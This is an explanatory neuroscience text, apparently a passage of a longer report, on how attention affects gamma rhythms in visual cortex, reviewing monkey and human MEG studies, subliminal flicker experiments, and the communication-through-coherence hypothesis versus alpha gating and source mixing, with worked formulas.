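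Chalk's team favours an explanation based on inhibition. A V1 neuron is inhibited when a stimulus extends beyond its receptive field into the surround, so larger stimuli can lower firing rates while strengthening gamma, as Ray and Maunsell found with gratings. The monkeys had to watch a tiny spot at the centre of the bar and could ignore the rest. If attending to the spot reduced the surround's influence, the neurons would fire more and gamma would weaken. The change in synchrony would then be a by-product of attention, with no function of its own.

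This fits the finding that gamma power fell most for long bars, but other results fit less well. Gamma also fell for bars short enough to lie entirely within the receptive field, where there should be little surround inhibition to remove. In an earlier experiment that Chalk and colleagues cite, attention changed the size of the region over which V1 neurons add up their input, without reducing surround suppression. Chalk and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but they mention that V4 gets strong feedback from the frontal cortex and V1 gets none directly, so attention may reach the two areas in different ways.

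Other recordings in monkeys leave it unclear whether attention normally raises or lowers V1 gamma. Magazzini and Singh cite two experiments in which attention had no obvious effect on its amplitude. They suggest that high-contrast stimuli may have driven gamma so close to its maximum that attention could not raise it further. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Chalk's results, in which attention changed gamma power most at high contrast.

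Competition between stimuli could matter more. When two objects are close together, the V1 neurons responding to each can send signals to the same V4 neurons, and attention has to favour one set. Chalk's two bars didn't compete in this way because they were in opposite halves of the visual field. Bosman and colleagues (2012) did use competing stimuli, and found that attention raised the frequency of V1 gamma. Perhaps attention only needs to change V1 gamma when there is a competitor to suppress. But the increase in V4 can't depend on such competition, because Chalk's team found it with stimuli in opposite halves of the visual field.

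A rhythm could also affect communication through its timing instead of its strength. Chalk and colleagues tested whether attention changed when in the gamma cycle V1 neurons fired, and found no significant effect. But they recorded the spikes and the field from the same electrode, and Das and Ray (2018) warn in *Effect of Stimulus Contrast and Visual Attention on Spike-Gamma Phase Relationship* that this can bias phase estimates.

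### Stronger gamma in human V1 and V2

Magazzini and Singh looked for these effects in people, using MEG. An arrow cued participants to attend to the left or right. A large, high-contrast grating then appeared on one side and a short line on the other. After one to three seconds, the stimulus on the cued side tilted for 30 milliseconds before a mask covered it, and participants reported the direction of the tilt. The line was too small to produce much gamma, so nearly all the recorded gamma came from the grating. Participants attended to the grating on half of the trials and ignored it on the rest.

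This solves a technical problem with locating MEG sources. The left and right halves of V1 face each other across the middle of the brain, so when stimuli appear on both sides, the usual method can cancel out part of the signal. That may be one reason earlier experiments on people often found no effect of attention on gamma in V1 and V2. For example, in *Neuronal Synchronization along the Dorsal Visual Pathway Reflects the Focus of Spatial Attention*, Siegel, Donner and colleagues showed eight people moving dots on both sides. While the dots were visible, attention raised gamma in later visual areas and the parietal cortex, but in V1 and V2 the clearest increase was at 15–35 Hz, below the gamma range. Before the dots appeared, attention lowered gamma at 60–100 Hz around V1 and V2.

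Magazzini and Singh showed people only one grating and found 5–10% more gamma power (30–70 Hz) in V1/V2 when they attended to it. Of the 20 participants, 18 had a measurable gamma response, and 16 of these had data good enough for the main analysis of peak amplitude and frequency. The amplitude increase was clear (p = 0.001). A search across the whole brain also found a significant increase in gamma that extended into the region of V4. The researchers then ran a separate test at the spot in that region where the difference was largest, so that test overstates the evidence.

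Attention did not change the peak frequency of gamma (p = 0.36). The centre of the spectrum, the average frequency weighted by power, was 51.3 Hz for attended gratings and 50.5 Hz for ignored ones. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Magazzini and Singh decided to test for it only after looking at the data. They describe it as a shift of about 1 Hz, but it is safer to treat it as a suggestion for a future experiment. The unchanged peak does not contradict Bosman and colleagues, because the grating and the line were on opposite sides and did not compete for the same neurons.

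The increase in V1/V2 appears to contradict Chalk's results. The experiment on people couldn't separate V1 from V2, and attention might affect the two areas differently. It also had no condition in which people attended to both sides equally, so the difference could come from gamma falling when people ignored the grating. This wouldn't remove the conflict, because Chalk's experiment also compared attending to a stimulus with attending elsewhere.

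Magazzini and Singh suggest another explanation, which is that the two methods measure different things. An electrode in V1 picks up roughly a millimetre of cortex, while MEG covers a much larger area and mostly detects activity that is in step across it. Suppose that area contains N patches of cortex, each with gamma power p, and the average correlation between any two of them is r. The power of their sum is

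P = Np[1 + (N − 1)r]

When N is large, this is close to N²pr. If attention lowers p by 10% but raises r from 0.10 to 0.12, P changes by a factor of about 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08. The electrode would record a 10% fall and the MEG scanner an 8% rise. These values of p and r are invented, and finding the real ones would require an experiment with many electrodes spread across V1. But the calculation shows that both results could be correct, and that gamma measured outside the head can rise without the rhythm getting stronger in any one patch of cortex.

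The claim that attention raises gamma is well supported for V4 but unsettled for V1. If attention worked by strengthening gamma everywhere, gamma should also rise in V1, where neurons fire more for attended stimuli. Chalk and colleagues conclude that synchronisation is unlikely to be a universal way of amplifying relevant signals in the cortex. It could still amplify them in some areas, or between areas.

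### A flicker too fast to notice

All these experiments changed attention and measured gamma, but doing the reverse would better test whether the rhythm does anything. In *50 Hz flicker triggers attentional selection without awareness* (2009), Bauer, Cheadle and colleagues tried this with a flickering screen. Neurons in the visual cortex can follow a flicker at gamma frequencies, even when it is too fast for people to see.

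Participants watched three striped patches. One patch flickered at 50 Hz, while the other two were redrawn 100 times a second, too fast to drive a rhythmic response. The stripes in one patch then became slightly wider or narrower, and participants reported which patch had changed. They were 23 milliseconds faster when the patch that had been flickering changed, and 19 of the 20 participants showed this advantage. In a separate test, people asked to find the flickering patch were right 34% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

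The effect seemed specific to gamma. It appeared at 40 and 50 Hz but not at 25, 30 or 35 Hz, and irregular flicker didn't produce it either. The 50 Hz flicker also helped people distinguish smaller changes when they had no time pressure, so it didn't just make them press a key faster.

Another version used two patches, and the researchers told six people that the change would occur opposite the flicker on 80% of trials. With a visible 25 Hz flicker, people used this information and responded 154 milliseconds faster when the change came at the likely place. With the 50 Hz flicker, they responded 19 milliseconds slower there, as if the flicker had drawn their attention toward the unlikely place without their knowing.

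If this interpretation is right, a gamma rhythm can attract attention without awareness of the flicker. People saw all three patches clearly and missed only the flicker, so the experiment doesn't involve attention to an unseen object, unlike the ones involving GY's blind field. Bauer and colleagues also recorded no brain activity, so they had to assume that the flicker produced gamma in the relevant neurons.

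van Diepen, Born and colleagues (2010), in *Visual Flicker in the Gamma-Band Range Does Not Draw Attention*, noticed a problem when they recreated the display. At the moment the stripes changed, the flickering patch switched from 50 to 100 Hz, and this switch looked like a faint flash. A high-speed camera confirmed that there was no flash on the screen, so the visual system must have created it. People could locate the flickering patch 54% of the time when the flicker stopped partway through and 40% when it continued, so even the flicker itself wasn't completely invisible.

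Their paper often counts as a failure to reproduce the original effect, but they did reproduce it when they used the original kind of flicker. What they showed is that it depended on the details:

| Flicker | Change to detect | Advantage at the flickering patch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz, stopping at the change | Slight change in the stripes | 21 ms |
| 50 Hz, continuing after the change | Slight change in the stripes | 2 ms (not significant) |
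| 50 Hz, stopping at the change | Obvious reversal of light and dark | 4 ms (not significant) |
| 70 Hz, continuing after the change | Slight change in the stripes | 11 ms |

The first two rows suggest that people were mistaking the flash for the slight change they were looking for. Their errors support this. When the flicker stopped and people chose a wrong patch, 81% of those choices were the patch that had been flickering. When the flicker continued, 55% of the wrong choices were the flickering patch, which is close to chance. The flash could also explain the result with two patches, because it came at the same moment as the change, too late to serve as a warning.

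The result in the last row is harder to explain away, because nobody could tell the 70 Hz flicker from a steady patch and people showed no tendency to confuse it with the change. To see whether the 11-millisecond advantage reflected attention, van Diepen and colleagues showed a single patch in the centre of the screen, so there was nothing to select. People were 9 milliseconds slower with 70 Hz flicker than with 140 Hz. Invisible differences in flicker can therefore affect reaction times without selection, but this effect ran in the opposite direction, so it doesn't explain the advantage.

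Bauer's group replied in Cheadle, Parton and colleagues (2011), *Subliminal gamma flicker draws attention even in the absence of transition-flash cues*. They accepted that the flash was real, but still found an advantage of about 15 milliseconds after removing it. In later work, on a display that refreshes 480 times a second and can produce a smooth flicker, visible flicker strongly attracted attention, but flicker too fast to see had no measurable effect. It is therefore doubtful that invisible flicker attracts attention, and any effect is small.

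### Whether flicker changes the brain's own gamma

Even if the effect is reliable, it doesn't show what the flicker does in the brain. Bauer and colleagues wanted the flicker to imitate the gamma that attention normally produces. It could do this through entrainment, in which the brain's own rhythm shifts its frequency and timing to match the flicker. Alternatively, neurons could respond to each flash separately while the brain's own rhythm continues unchanged.

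Duecker, Gutteling and colleagues (2021), in *No Evidence for Entrainment*, used MEG to find out which of these happens. Participants first watched moving rings, which produce a strong gamma rhythm whose frequency differs from person to person. The researchers then made the rings flicker at one of 20 frequencies from 52 to 90 Hz. They analysed the 22 people whose own gamma was at 58 Hz or above, so they could also test flicker well below each person's frequency.

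The visual cortex followed the flicker up to about 80 Hz, but the brain's own gamma continued at its usual frequency. The response to the flicker weakened steadily as the flicker got faster. If the flicker were driving the brain's own gamma, one would expect a stronger response near each person's gamma frequency, but there was none. The two signals also seemed to come from different places in the visual cortex.

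Lobo, Brookes and Bauer (2021), in *Can the causal role of brain oscillations be studied through rhythmic brain stimulation?*, got a more mixed result with 14 people and a grating that flickered at 60 Hz. (This is Markus Bauer, not the Frank Bauer of the 2009 experiment.) The brain's own gamma also coexisted with the flicker response here, and it kept its peak frequency in about half of the participants. In some of the others, the peak moved to 60 Hz. The flicker also seemed to strengthen gamma at neighbouring frequencies, especially in people whose own rhythm was already close to 60 Hz. But the overall increase was no longer significant once the researchers filtered out the 60 Hz signal, so much of it may have been the flicker response spreading into nearby frequencies in the analysis.

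The flicker made no measurable difference to how quickly or accurately people noticed a change in the grating. This doesn't directly contradict Bauer's group, because there was only one grating and people didn't have to choose where to attend. With 14 people, the experiment could also have missed an effect of 15 milliseconds.

Lobo and colleagues found the same link between gamma and reaction time that Womelsdorf's team had reported in monkeys. When the grating was steady, people had stronger gamma on their fastest trials than on their slowest. When it flickered, reaction time was related to the strength of the 60 Hz response, but no longer measurably to the brain's own gamma. An externally imposed rhythm may therefore partly replace the brain's own gamma as a predictor of reaction time, although people were no faster overall with flicker. Alternatively, both signals may simply reflect how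 strongly the visual cortex is responding to the grating, which would also predict how soon people notice a change.

The two MEG experiments undermine the assumption that made the 2009 claim important, that flicker at a gamma frequency reproduces the brain's own gamma. They do not test the claim directly, because neither used 50 Hz flicker or measured whether flicker attracts attention. Methods that act directly on the neurons generating the rhythm, such as light-driven stimulation of inhibitory neurons in mice, are better for testing whether gamma contributes to attention.

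## Communication through coherence: how a rhythm could route signals

Attention could change gamma in V4 without the change serving any function. In 2005, Pascal Fries proposed that the rhythm does have a function, which is to route signals, in a hypothesis called communication through coherence (CTC).

Communication through coherence addresses the competition between nearby objects for the same V4 neurons. Suppose someone is looking at two striped patches that are close together. Group A in V1 responds to the left patch and group B to the right, and both send signals to group C in V4. If the person attends to the left patch, C should respond mainly to A. A moment later, it may need to respond to B instead. The nerve fibres from A and B don't change in that time, so something else has to change how much each group influences C.

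Jensen and Mazaheri (2010), in *Shaping Functional Architecture by Oscillatory Alpha Activity*, compare three ways the brain could redirect signals like this. Connections between neurons could strengthen or weaken within a fraction of a second. Sender and receiver could align their rhythms, as in CTC. Jensen and Mazaheri favour the third option, that inhibition could shut down whatever the task doesn't need.

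### The mechanism, step by step

Communication through coherence (CTC) starts from the loop between excitatory and inhibitory neurons that generates gamma. Inhibition follows each burst of firing, so the receiving neurons respond well to input for only a short part of each cycle.

A's neurons also fire rhythmically, so their signals reach C in volleys. A volley that arrives while C is responsive makes C's excitatory neurons fire. It also triggers C's inhibitory neurons, which end the responsive period. If the inhibition wears off just as A's next volley arrives, that volley gets through too. B's volleys arrive at other times, when C is inhibited.

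In this process, A entrains C. The incoming volleys set the timing of C's rhythm, so no other timing signal is needed. The flicker experiments found little sign that a flickering screen entrains the visual cortex's own gamma, but they didn't test whether one cortical area can entrain another. In an abstract for a talk at the University of Trento, Fries describes the result as a communication protocol, in which the higher area is most excitable exactly when the lower area's signal arrives. Other researchers call the same idea routing by synchrony. Lisitsyn (2020) describes the volleys as packages of information.

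A fast rhythm should be well suited to routing signals between brain areas. Jensen and Mazaheri point out that an excitatory input affects the receiving neuron for about 10 to 15 milliseconds. Inputs that arrive within that time add up, so neurons that fire together at 60–100 Hz should have a strong effect on the next area.

Inhibition makes timing even more important. Börgers and Kopell (2008), in *Gamma oscillations and stimulus selection*, note that inhibition in effect makes neurons leakier. The charge from one input drains away sooner, so inputs must arrive closer together to make the neuron fire. In their model, a coherent input at a gamma frequency can stop a less coherent competitor from having much effect, as long as the receiving network contains fast-acting inhibitory neurons. The inhibition triggered by each volley of the coherent input lasts about as long as a gamma cycle, so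 the next volley arrives before a competitor has much chance to make the network fire. A 10 Hz rhythm would leave a long gap between the end of the inhibition and the next volley.

Cortical networks also seem to be tuned to this range. According to *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input*, the cortex has a prominent resonance at 30–90 Hz, meaning it amplifies input at those frequencies more than at others.

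### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much the timing could matter. Let the sender's output rise and fall as

r(1 + a cos ωt)

where r is its average firing rate, a is the depth of its rhythm (from 0 for steady firing to 1 for firing that stops completely once per cycle) and ω is 2π times the frequency. Let the receiver's gain, which is how strongly it responds to a given input, be

g(1 + b cos(ωt − Δ))

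where g is the average gain, b is the depth of the receiver's rhythm and Δ is how far the receiver lags behind the sender. The signal that gets through at each moment is the product of the two. Over many cycles, the separate cosine terms average to zero, but the product of the two cosines averages to ½ cos Δ. The mean transmitted signal is therefore

rg(1 + (ab/2) cos Δ)

With a = b = 0.8 and rg = 1, the signal that gets through is 1.32 when the sender is aligned with the receiver (Δ = 0°) and 0.68 when it is in the opposite phase (Δ = 180°). If the sender's phase drifts relative to the receiver's, the signal averages 1.00, the same as with no rhythm. Alignment therefore nearly doubles the signal compared with opposite phase, but adds only 32% compared with a drifting phase.

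Two senders in opposite phases can both be perfectly coherent with the receiver, even if one has the best possible timing and the other the worst. So despite the theory's name, coherence is not enough for good communication, because the phase also has to be right.

Real rhythms drift, so the phase difference varies from moment to moment, and cos Δ becomes PLV × cos Δ₀, where PLV is the phase-locking value and Δ₀ is the average phase difference. With a phase-locking value of 0.3 and ideal average timing, the sender in the example gets 1.10 through instead of 1.32. If the locking between two areas is weak, the routing effect could easily be too small to matter.

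Smooth waves like these can never completely block a competing sender. Even at full depth (a = b = 1), the opposed sender still transmits 0.50, while the aligned sender transmits 1.50. Fries makes a stronger claim in *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015), where he describes short periods of excitation followed by longer inhibition. If C responds during only a quarter of each cycle, with four times its average gain, and each sender fires in bursts that fit inside that window, then the aligned sender transmits 4.00, the opposed sender transmits nothing, and a drifting sender still averages 1.00. The mechanism's selectivity depends heavily on the shape of the rhythm, and a power spectrum shows little of that shape.

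In the formula, raising A's firing rate, r, by 32% without changing any rhythm favours A as much as aligning it with the receiver did in the first example. Attention raises firing rates, so a stronger response in C to the attended patch is not by itself evidence for CTC.

### Signals take time to arrive

So far, the example has left out the time that signals take to travel from A to C. If this delay is τ, the formula becomes

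rg(1 + (ab/2) cos(Δ − ωτ))

and the best lag for the receiver is exactly τ. At 60 Hz a cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so a delay of 4 milliseconds shifts the phase by about 86 degrees. If A and C peaked at the same moment, A's volleys would arrive almost a quarter of a cycle late, and the transmitted signal would fall from 1.32 to 1.02. Nearly all the benefit would be gone. It returns if C lags A by 4 milliseconds, which is what one would expect if A's volleys set C's timing.

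But that lag weakens signals going the other way. C's volleys leave 4 milliseconds after A's peak and take another 4 milliseconds to reach A. They arrive 8 milliseconds late, about 173 degrees of the gamma cycle, and only 0.68 gets through. A single gamma rhythm with a delay can therefore favour signals in one direction only by weakening those in the other.

The original theory dealt with this by proposing that one-way communication would involve a lag, while two-way communication would involve synchrony with no lag. Synchrony works if the delay is much shorter than a cycle. With a delay of 1 millisecond, signals in both directions would get 1.30 through.

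Recordings then showed that gamma synchrony between areas involves a lag. In *Communication through coherence with inter-areal delays* (2015), Bastos, Vezoli and Fries therefore revised the theory, proposing that two-way communication consists of two one-way processes, each with its own delay. They also reviewed evidence that forward and backward signals use different nerve pathways and different frequencies. Separate frequencies allow each direction to have the lag that suits it.

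### The 2015 version

According to *Rhythms for Cognition*, gamma (30–90 Hz) runs mainly forward, from lower visual areas to higher ones, while alpha-beta rhythms (8–20 Hz) run mainly backward and control the gamma. The summary of Fries's research on the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Neurodynamics* page gives different ranges, 40–90 Hz for the forward direction and 15–30 Hz for the backward one. It associates forward signals with information the brain could not predict, and backward signals with the predictions themselves.

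The evidence for the two directions comes largely from Granger causality, a statistical measure of how much the past of one signal helps to predict another. According to *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* (2023), Granger-causal influence in the visual system is stronger from lower to higher areas for gamma, and from higher to lower areas for beta. Beta influence from higher areas also strengthens gamma influence from lower areas.

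C can't favour A until something has made A's rhythm the more effective one. In the 2015 version of CTC, higher areas do this through slower rhythms, so gamma carries out the selection but doesn't determine what is attended to.

Fries also proposed that attention makes the gamma of the selected stimulus stronger and higher in frequency. But Chalk and colleagues found that attention weakened gamma in V1. The proposed increase in frequency is harder to interpret, because it isn't obvious how a slightly faster rhythm would give the selected stimulus an advantage.

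Suppose A runs at 65 Hz and B at 60 Hz, and their volleys start together. A's cycle lasts 15.4 milliseconds and B's lasts 16.7, so A's volley arrives 1.3 milliseconds before B's in the second cycle and 2.6 before it in the third. After four cycles, B is about 5 milliseconds behind, and A's volley has already triggered inhibition in C by the time B's arrives. From then on, most of B's volleys reach C while it is inhibited.

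A's advantage doesn't last, though, because B keeps falling behind until it is a whole cycle late, which takes 200 milliseconds. Shortly before that, B's volleys arrive just ahead of A's, and B could capture C. To prevent this, something would have to restart the two rhythms together more often than every 200 milliseconds.

Fries's last addition in 2015 could provide such a restart. He proposed that attention samples stimuli at 7–8 Hz, in the theta range, rather than continuously, so each cycle lasts 125 to 143 milliseconds. If each new sample reset the gamma rhythms, A would keep its lead.

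The idea of sampling rests partly on behaviour. When researchers vary the time between a cue and a faint target, people's success at detecting it rises and falls. *Interacting rhythms enhance sensitivity of target detection in a fronto-parietal computational model* gives the rates as about 8 Hz at the cued place and 4 Hz at an uncued place. These rates would make sense if attention took about eight samples a second and alternated between places when it had two to cover. Fries returned to the subject in a 2023 article, *Rhythmic attentional scanning*. On this view, attending to the left patch for several seconds is a series of brief visits, so the favoured route could change several times within a trial.

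*A Rhythmic Theory of Attention* (2019) gives theta (here 3–8 Hz) a somewhat different role. The attention network both favours some sensory input and directs eye movements, and these two functions can conflict. The paper proposes that theta keeps them apart by periodically changing the strength of the connections involved.

Researchers disagree about whether the sampling is truly rhythmic. Geoffrey Brookshire argued in 2022 that the usual analyses can mistake irregular fluctuations for a regular cycle. Re, Tosato, Fries and colleagues disputed this in a reply, *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually*. Raposo, Fiebelkorn and colleagues argue in *Human attention-guided visual perception is governed by rhythmic oscillations and aperiodic timescales* that both rhythmic and irregular fluctuations play a role. The core of CTC doesn't depend on the outcome, because an irregular reset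 would work just as well in the example above if it came often enough.

### Closing unwanted routes with a slower rhythm

Jensen and Mazaheri's alternative, gating by inhibition, focuses on the signals that the brain needs to keep out. It relies on the alpha rhythm (8–13 Hz), the strongest rhythm that EEG picks up from a healthy, awake person. Hans Berger discovered it in 1924. For most of the following century, researchers took it as a sign of rest, because it is strong when people sit with nothing to look at. According to *The alpha rhythm* (Jensen and Bonnefond, 2026), that view changed in the 2000s, when researchers found that alpha can increase with mental demands. They now see it as inhibition of the regions that a task doesn't need.

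Jensen and Mazaheri propose that alpha delivers this inhibition in pulses, about one every 100 milliseconds. Each pulse interrupts local gamma activity, and processing continues in the gap before the next one. Stronger alpha shortens the gaps. An 80-millisecond gap has room for nearly five cycles of 60 Hz gamma, while a 30-millisecond gap has room for fewer than two. Alpha can therefore reduce processing in an area by varying amounts as well as stop it.

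In one experiment they describe, people felt a pattern of electrical pulses on the right hand and had to remember it for two seconds. The left side of the brain handles touch on the right hand, so the touch areas on the right side were not needed. Alpha increased there, and people made more errors when it didn't increase enough. Gamma rose on the left side, but the rise was not correlated with performance. In this task, silencing the irrelevant area seemed to matter more than gamma in the relevant one, though a correlation can't show that the alpha improved performance.

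Alpha doesn't always seem to inhibit processing. Jensen and Mazaheri mention an experiment in which people detected faint touches best when the 10 Hz rhythm was at a medium level, not at its weakest. In monkeys, according to Jensen and Bonnefond, stronger alpha went with worse performance in V2 and V4 but better performance in the inferior temporal cortex.

CTC and gating by inhibition suit different patterns of connection. CTC was designed for two senders that converge on one receiver. When one sender connects to two receivers, entrainment alone can't choose between them, because the same volleys reach both. Gating by inhibition handles that case easily by silencing the receiver that isn't needed. It has more difficulty with two neighbouring patches, because alpha would have to be strong in group B and weak in group A, a few millimetres away in the same area.

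In a third proposal, which combines the two, A and C align their alpha rhythms, and alpha is weak in both, so they have long gaps at the same times. Gamma occurs within the gaps and passes from A to C. Alpha in B is strong and out of step with C, so B has only short gaps, at different times from C's. In *Top down control of cortical gamma band communication*, Quax, Jensen and Tiesinga used a computer model of two connected groups of neurons to test one part of this idea, that shifting the alpha phase of one area relative to the other changes the gamma coherence between them. They were interested in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that connects to many visual areas and could adjust their alpha rhythms.

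| | Communication through coherence | Gating by inhibition | Combined proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the wanted signal gets through | Its gamma entrains the receiver | Alpha is weak along its route | Alpha is weak, and aligned between sender and receiver |
| How the unwanted signal is kept out | It meets the inhibition in the receiver's gamma cycle | Strong alpha silences the area | Strong alpha, out of step with the receiver |
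| What gamma does | Selects and transmits | Reflects processing in the areas left open | Carries what alpha has selected |

If the combined proposal is right, step 2 of the argument needs changing, because alpha would do the routing and gamma would be the activity it routes. The gamma activity wouldn't need to be rhythmic, since a burst of irregular firing could pass through an alpha gap just as well. That would fit the experiments in which researchers couldn't tell whether they had measured a rhythm. CTC, however, requires a true rhythm with a usable phase in both areas.

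### Routing, binding and experience

*Interplay of Intrinsic and Synaptic Conductances in the Generation of High-Frequency Oscillations* describes two ideas about what gamma synchrony does. In binding, the older idea and the one that first made gamma synchrony famous, synchrony marks which features belong to one object. In CTC, synchrony instead routes signals by changing how much effect one group of neurons has on another.

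The binding idea requires synchrony between groups of neurons that respond to different features of the same object, and a lag between them would serve no purpose. CTC requires synchrony between a sending group and its receiver, which may respond to the same feature at successive stages, and a lag is part of the mechanism. If a person perceives an unattended object as a single thing, the groups responding to its features should be synchronised according to the binding idea, but CTC doesn't require that.

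The cat experiments of the late 1980s, in which one long bar synchronised distant neurons better than two short ones, are consistent with both binding and routing. Two groups of neurons that send signals to the same receiver affect it more if their spikes arrive together, so synchrony between neurons that respond to one object would also be useful for routing.

Crick and Koch's 1990 theory used binding as a step towards awareness, but CTC has no corresponding step. It explains how attention could make one signal more effective than another. Every quantity in the formula (firing rate, gain, depth of rhythm, phase and delay) describes transmission, and none depends on whether the person experiences anything.

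Fries also applies the theory outside perception. The *Neurodynamics* page describes synchrony between the motor cortex, the spinal cord and the muscles. This synchrony is strong in the beta band while a person holds a posture, and gamma synchrony replaces it when the person starts a new movement. Few people think synchrony with the spinal cord makes someone conscious of anything. If the same mechanism operates there and in vision, it can't be sufficient for awareness.

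According to the same summary, unattended stimuli fail to reach higher areas, and as a consequence "essentially, only the attended stimulus" affects conscious perception and behaviour. This resembles the gateway model, in which a stimulus has to attract attention to reach awareness, but CTC doesn't imply that model. With the smooth rhythms of the worked example, an ignored signal still gets 0.68 to 1.00 through, which may be enough for a person to see it. With short windows, a badly timed signal might not get through at all, but only if a competitor has already captured the receiver. In Wyart and Tallon-Baudry's experiment, a single faint grating appeared on one side of the screen, with no second grating to shut it out. CTC is therefore consistent with people often seeing the grating while attending to the other side.

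## Does coherence direct the signal flow or result from it?

If communication through coherence (CTC) is right, V4 should synchronise with whichever group of V1 neurons represents the attended stimulus, and experiments on monkeys have found that it does. But two areas can also become coherent because one sends rhythmic signals to the other. Coherence would then result from communication, and changing it would not redirect the signals.

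### V4 synchronises with the attended input

Bosman, Schoffelen and colleagues (2012), in *Attentional stimulus selection through selective synchronization between monkey visual areas*, set up the kind of competition that CTC is supposed to resolve. They recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain while monkeys viewed two stimuli that activated different sites in V1 but the same site in V4. When only one stimulus was present, its V1 site synchronised with V4 at 60–80 Hz. When both were present, V4 synchronised mainly with the V1 site representing the relevant stimulus. The V4 site responded equally strongly to either stimulus, so a better connection from one of the V1 sites is unlikely to explain this. The gamma influence ran mostly from V1 to V4, as CTC predicts.

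Gregoriou, Gotts and colleagues (2009), in *High-Frequency, Long-Range Coupling Between Prefrontal and Visual Cortex During Attention*, studied visual area V4 and the frontal eye field, an area at the front of the brain that helps control eye movements and attention. Attention increased the gamma coupling between the two areas. The coupling seemed to start in the frontal eye field, with a time shift of about 8 to 13 milliseconds. Gregoriou and colleagues suggest that this shift allows for the time signals need to travel and take effect, so that spikes from one area affect the other most strongly.

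A shift of this size could help signals in both directions. At 50 Hz, a cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. If signals take 10 milliseconds to travel and V4 peaks 10 milliseconds after the frontal eye field, the frontal eye field's volleys reach V4 at its peak. V4's volleys reach the frontal eye field 10 milliseconds later, when it peaks again. The direction of the coupling is harder to reconcile with the 2015 version of CTC, in which gamma runs mainly forward, because the frontal eye field usually ranks above V4 in the visual hierarchy.

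Synchrony between areas also predicts behaviour. Rohenkohl (2018), in *Gamma Synchronization between V1 and V4 Improves Behavioral Performance*, examined the phase relation between V1 and V4 just before a stimulus changed. The further this relation was from its average, the more slowly the monkeys responded. It accounted for reaction-time differences of 13–31 milliseconds, but only for the attended stimulus. The power or phase of gamma within either area didn't explain these differences. *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* extends the finding to 15 areas in two monkeys. Responses were slower when phase relations were unusual in the gamma band among visual areas, or in the beta band among areas nearer the front of the brain.

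CTC also predicts that information about the attended stimulus should arrive in V4 in pulses. Lisitsyn, Grothe and colleagues tested this in *Signal transfer of visual stimuli to V4 occurs in gamma-rhythmic, pulsed information packages* by showing monkeys two shapes within the receptive field of the same V4 neurons. The brightness of each shape changed randomly and independently every 10 milliseconds, so the researchers could measure how closely V4 activity followed each one. In both monkeys, V4 followed the attended shape more closely at the peak of the gamma cycle than at the trough, and the effect was larger when gamma was stronger. For the ignored shape, spiking activity showed no significant difference between peak and trough.

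Lisitsyn and colleagues defined the peak as the phase at which the V4 neurons fired most, so part of the effect could come from more spikes carrying information. More spikes should also have made V4 activity track the ignored shape better, although that signal may have been too weak for the improvement to show.

### How coherence arises without routing

In 2021, Marius Schneider, Martin Vinck and colleagues offered a simpler explanation of coherence between areas, called source mixing. When V1 neurons fire, they produce electrical currents in the V4 neurons they connect to, and those currents contribute to the local field potential in V4. The V4 recording therefore contains a partial copy of V1's rhythm, even if the V4 neurons don't fire in response.

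The amount of coherence this produces follows from the definition of coherence near the start of the report. At a given frequency, let X be the sender's signal, with average power S. Let the receiver's signal be

Y = n + wX

where w is the strength of the connection and n is the receiver's own activity, which is unrelated to X and has average power N. Because n and X are unrelated, the average of XY\* has magnitude wS, and the average power of Y is w²S + N. Coherence (which some papers call squared coherence) is then

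C = (wS)² / [S(w²S + N)] = w²S / (w²S + N)

With w = 0.3, S = 10 and N = 1, coherence is 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. If the sender's power doubles to 20, coherence rises to 1.8/2.8, or 0.64, even though the connection is no stronger. For this to happen, the receiver needs no rhythm of its own and no periods of high and low excitability.

A delay between the areas doesn't affect the result, because it shifts the phase difference by the same amount on every trial. The forward direction of influence in Bosman's recordings is therefore not evidence against source mixing, since a copy always comes after the original. The lag that Gregoriou and colleagues measured isn't evidence against it either, because they found a similar time shift across a range of frequencies, as a delayed copy would produce.

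More of the sender's signal does reach the receiver in this example, so source mixing is compatible with communication. But the extra signal raises the coherence, which has no influence on the signal. In CTC, too, incoming volleys produce the coherence, by setting the timing of the receiver's rhythm. The two accounts differ over w, which stays the same at every phase in source mixing but in effect rises and falls during each gamma cycle in CTC. Measuring coherence can't settle which account is right, so researchers have to find out whether a signal's timing changes its effect.

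Source mixing might also account for some of the link with reaction times. The smaller V1's contribution to the V4 signal is relative to V4's unrelated activity, the further that activity can pull the phase difference from its usual value. An unusual phase relation would then indicate that little of V1's signal was getting through, and that weak transmission alone could slow the response. Rohenkohl's controls count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which gamma in V1 happens to be weak on slow trials. They don't rule out every version, because transmission could vary without a measurable change in local gamma power.

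### A small change in frequency

The 2021 account has trouble explaining Bosman's experiment. Attention increased coherence there without changing V1 gamma power, so a rise in S can't explain the increase. A rise in S is an even worse explanation when attention lowers V1 gamma, as it did in Chalk and colleagues' experiments.

Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023), in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*, noted that attention had also raised the frequency of gamma. In Bosman's recordings, gamma at the relevant V1 site peaked 2–3 Hz higher than at the irrelevant site, and 4–6 Hz higher than in V4. Ferro, van Kempen and colleagues (2021), in *Directed information exchange between cortical layers in macaque V1 and V4*, found that attention raised the gamma peak of coherence between sites within V1 from 35.5 to 36.5 Hz in one monkey and from 47.5 to 49.6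 Hz in the other.

A change in frequency can raise coherence because N, the receiver's own activity, varies with frequency and is greatest near the receiver's own gamma peak. A signal a few hertz above that peak stands out more from the receiver's own fluctuations than a signal at the peak. If N is 1 at the sender's old frequency and 0.6 at the new one, and w and S are unchanged, coherence rises from 0.47 to 0.60.

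These invented values show how different causes can have similar effects on coherence:

| What changes | w | S | N | Coherence | Power reaching the receiver (w²S) | That power divided by S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| The sender's rhythm gets stronger | 0.3 | 20 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| The sender's rhythm moves to a frequency where the receiver is quieter | 0.3 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
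| The connection gets stronger | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.16 |

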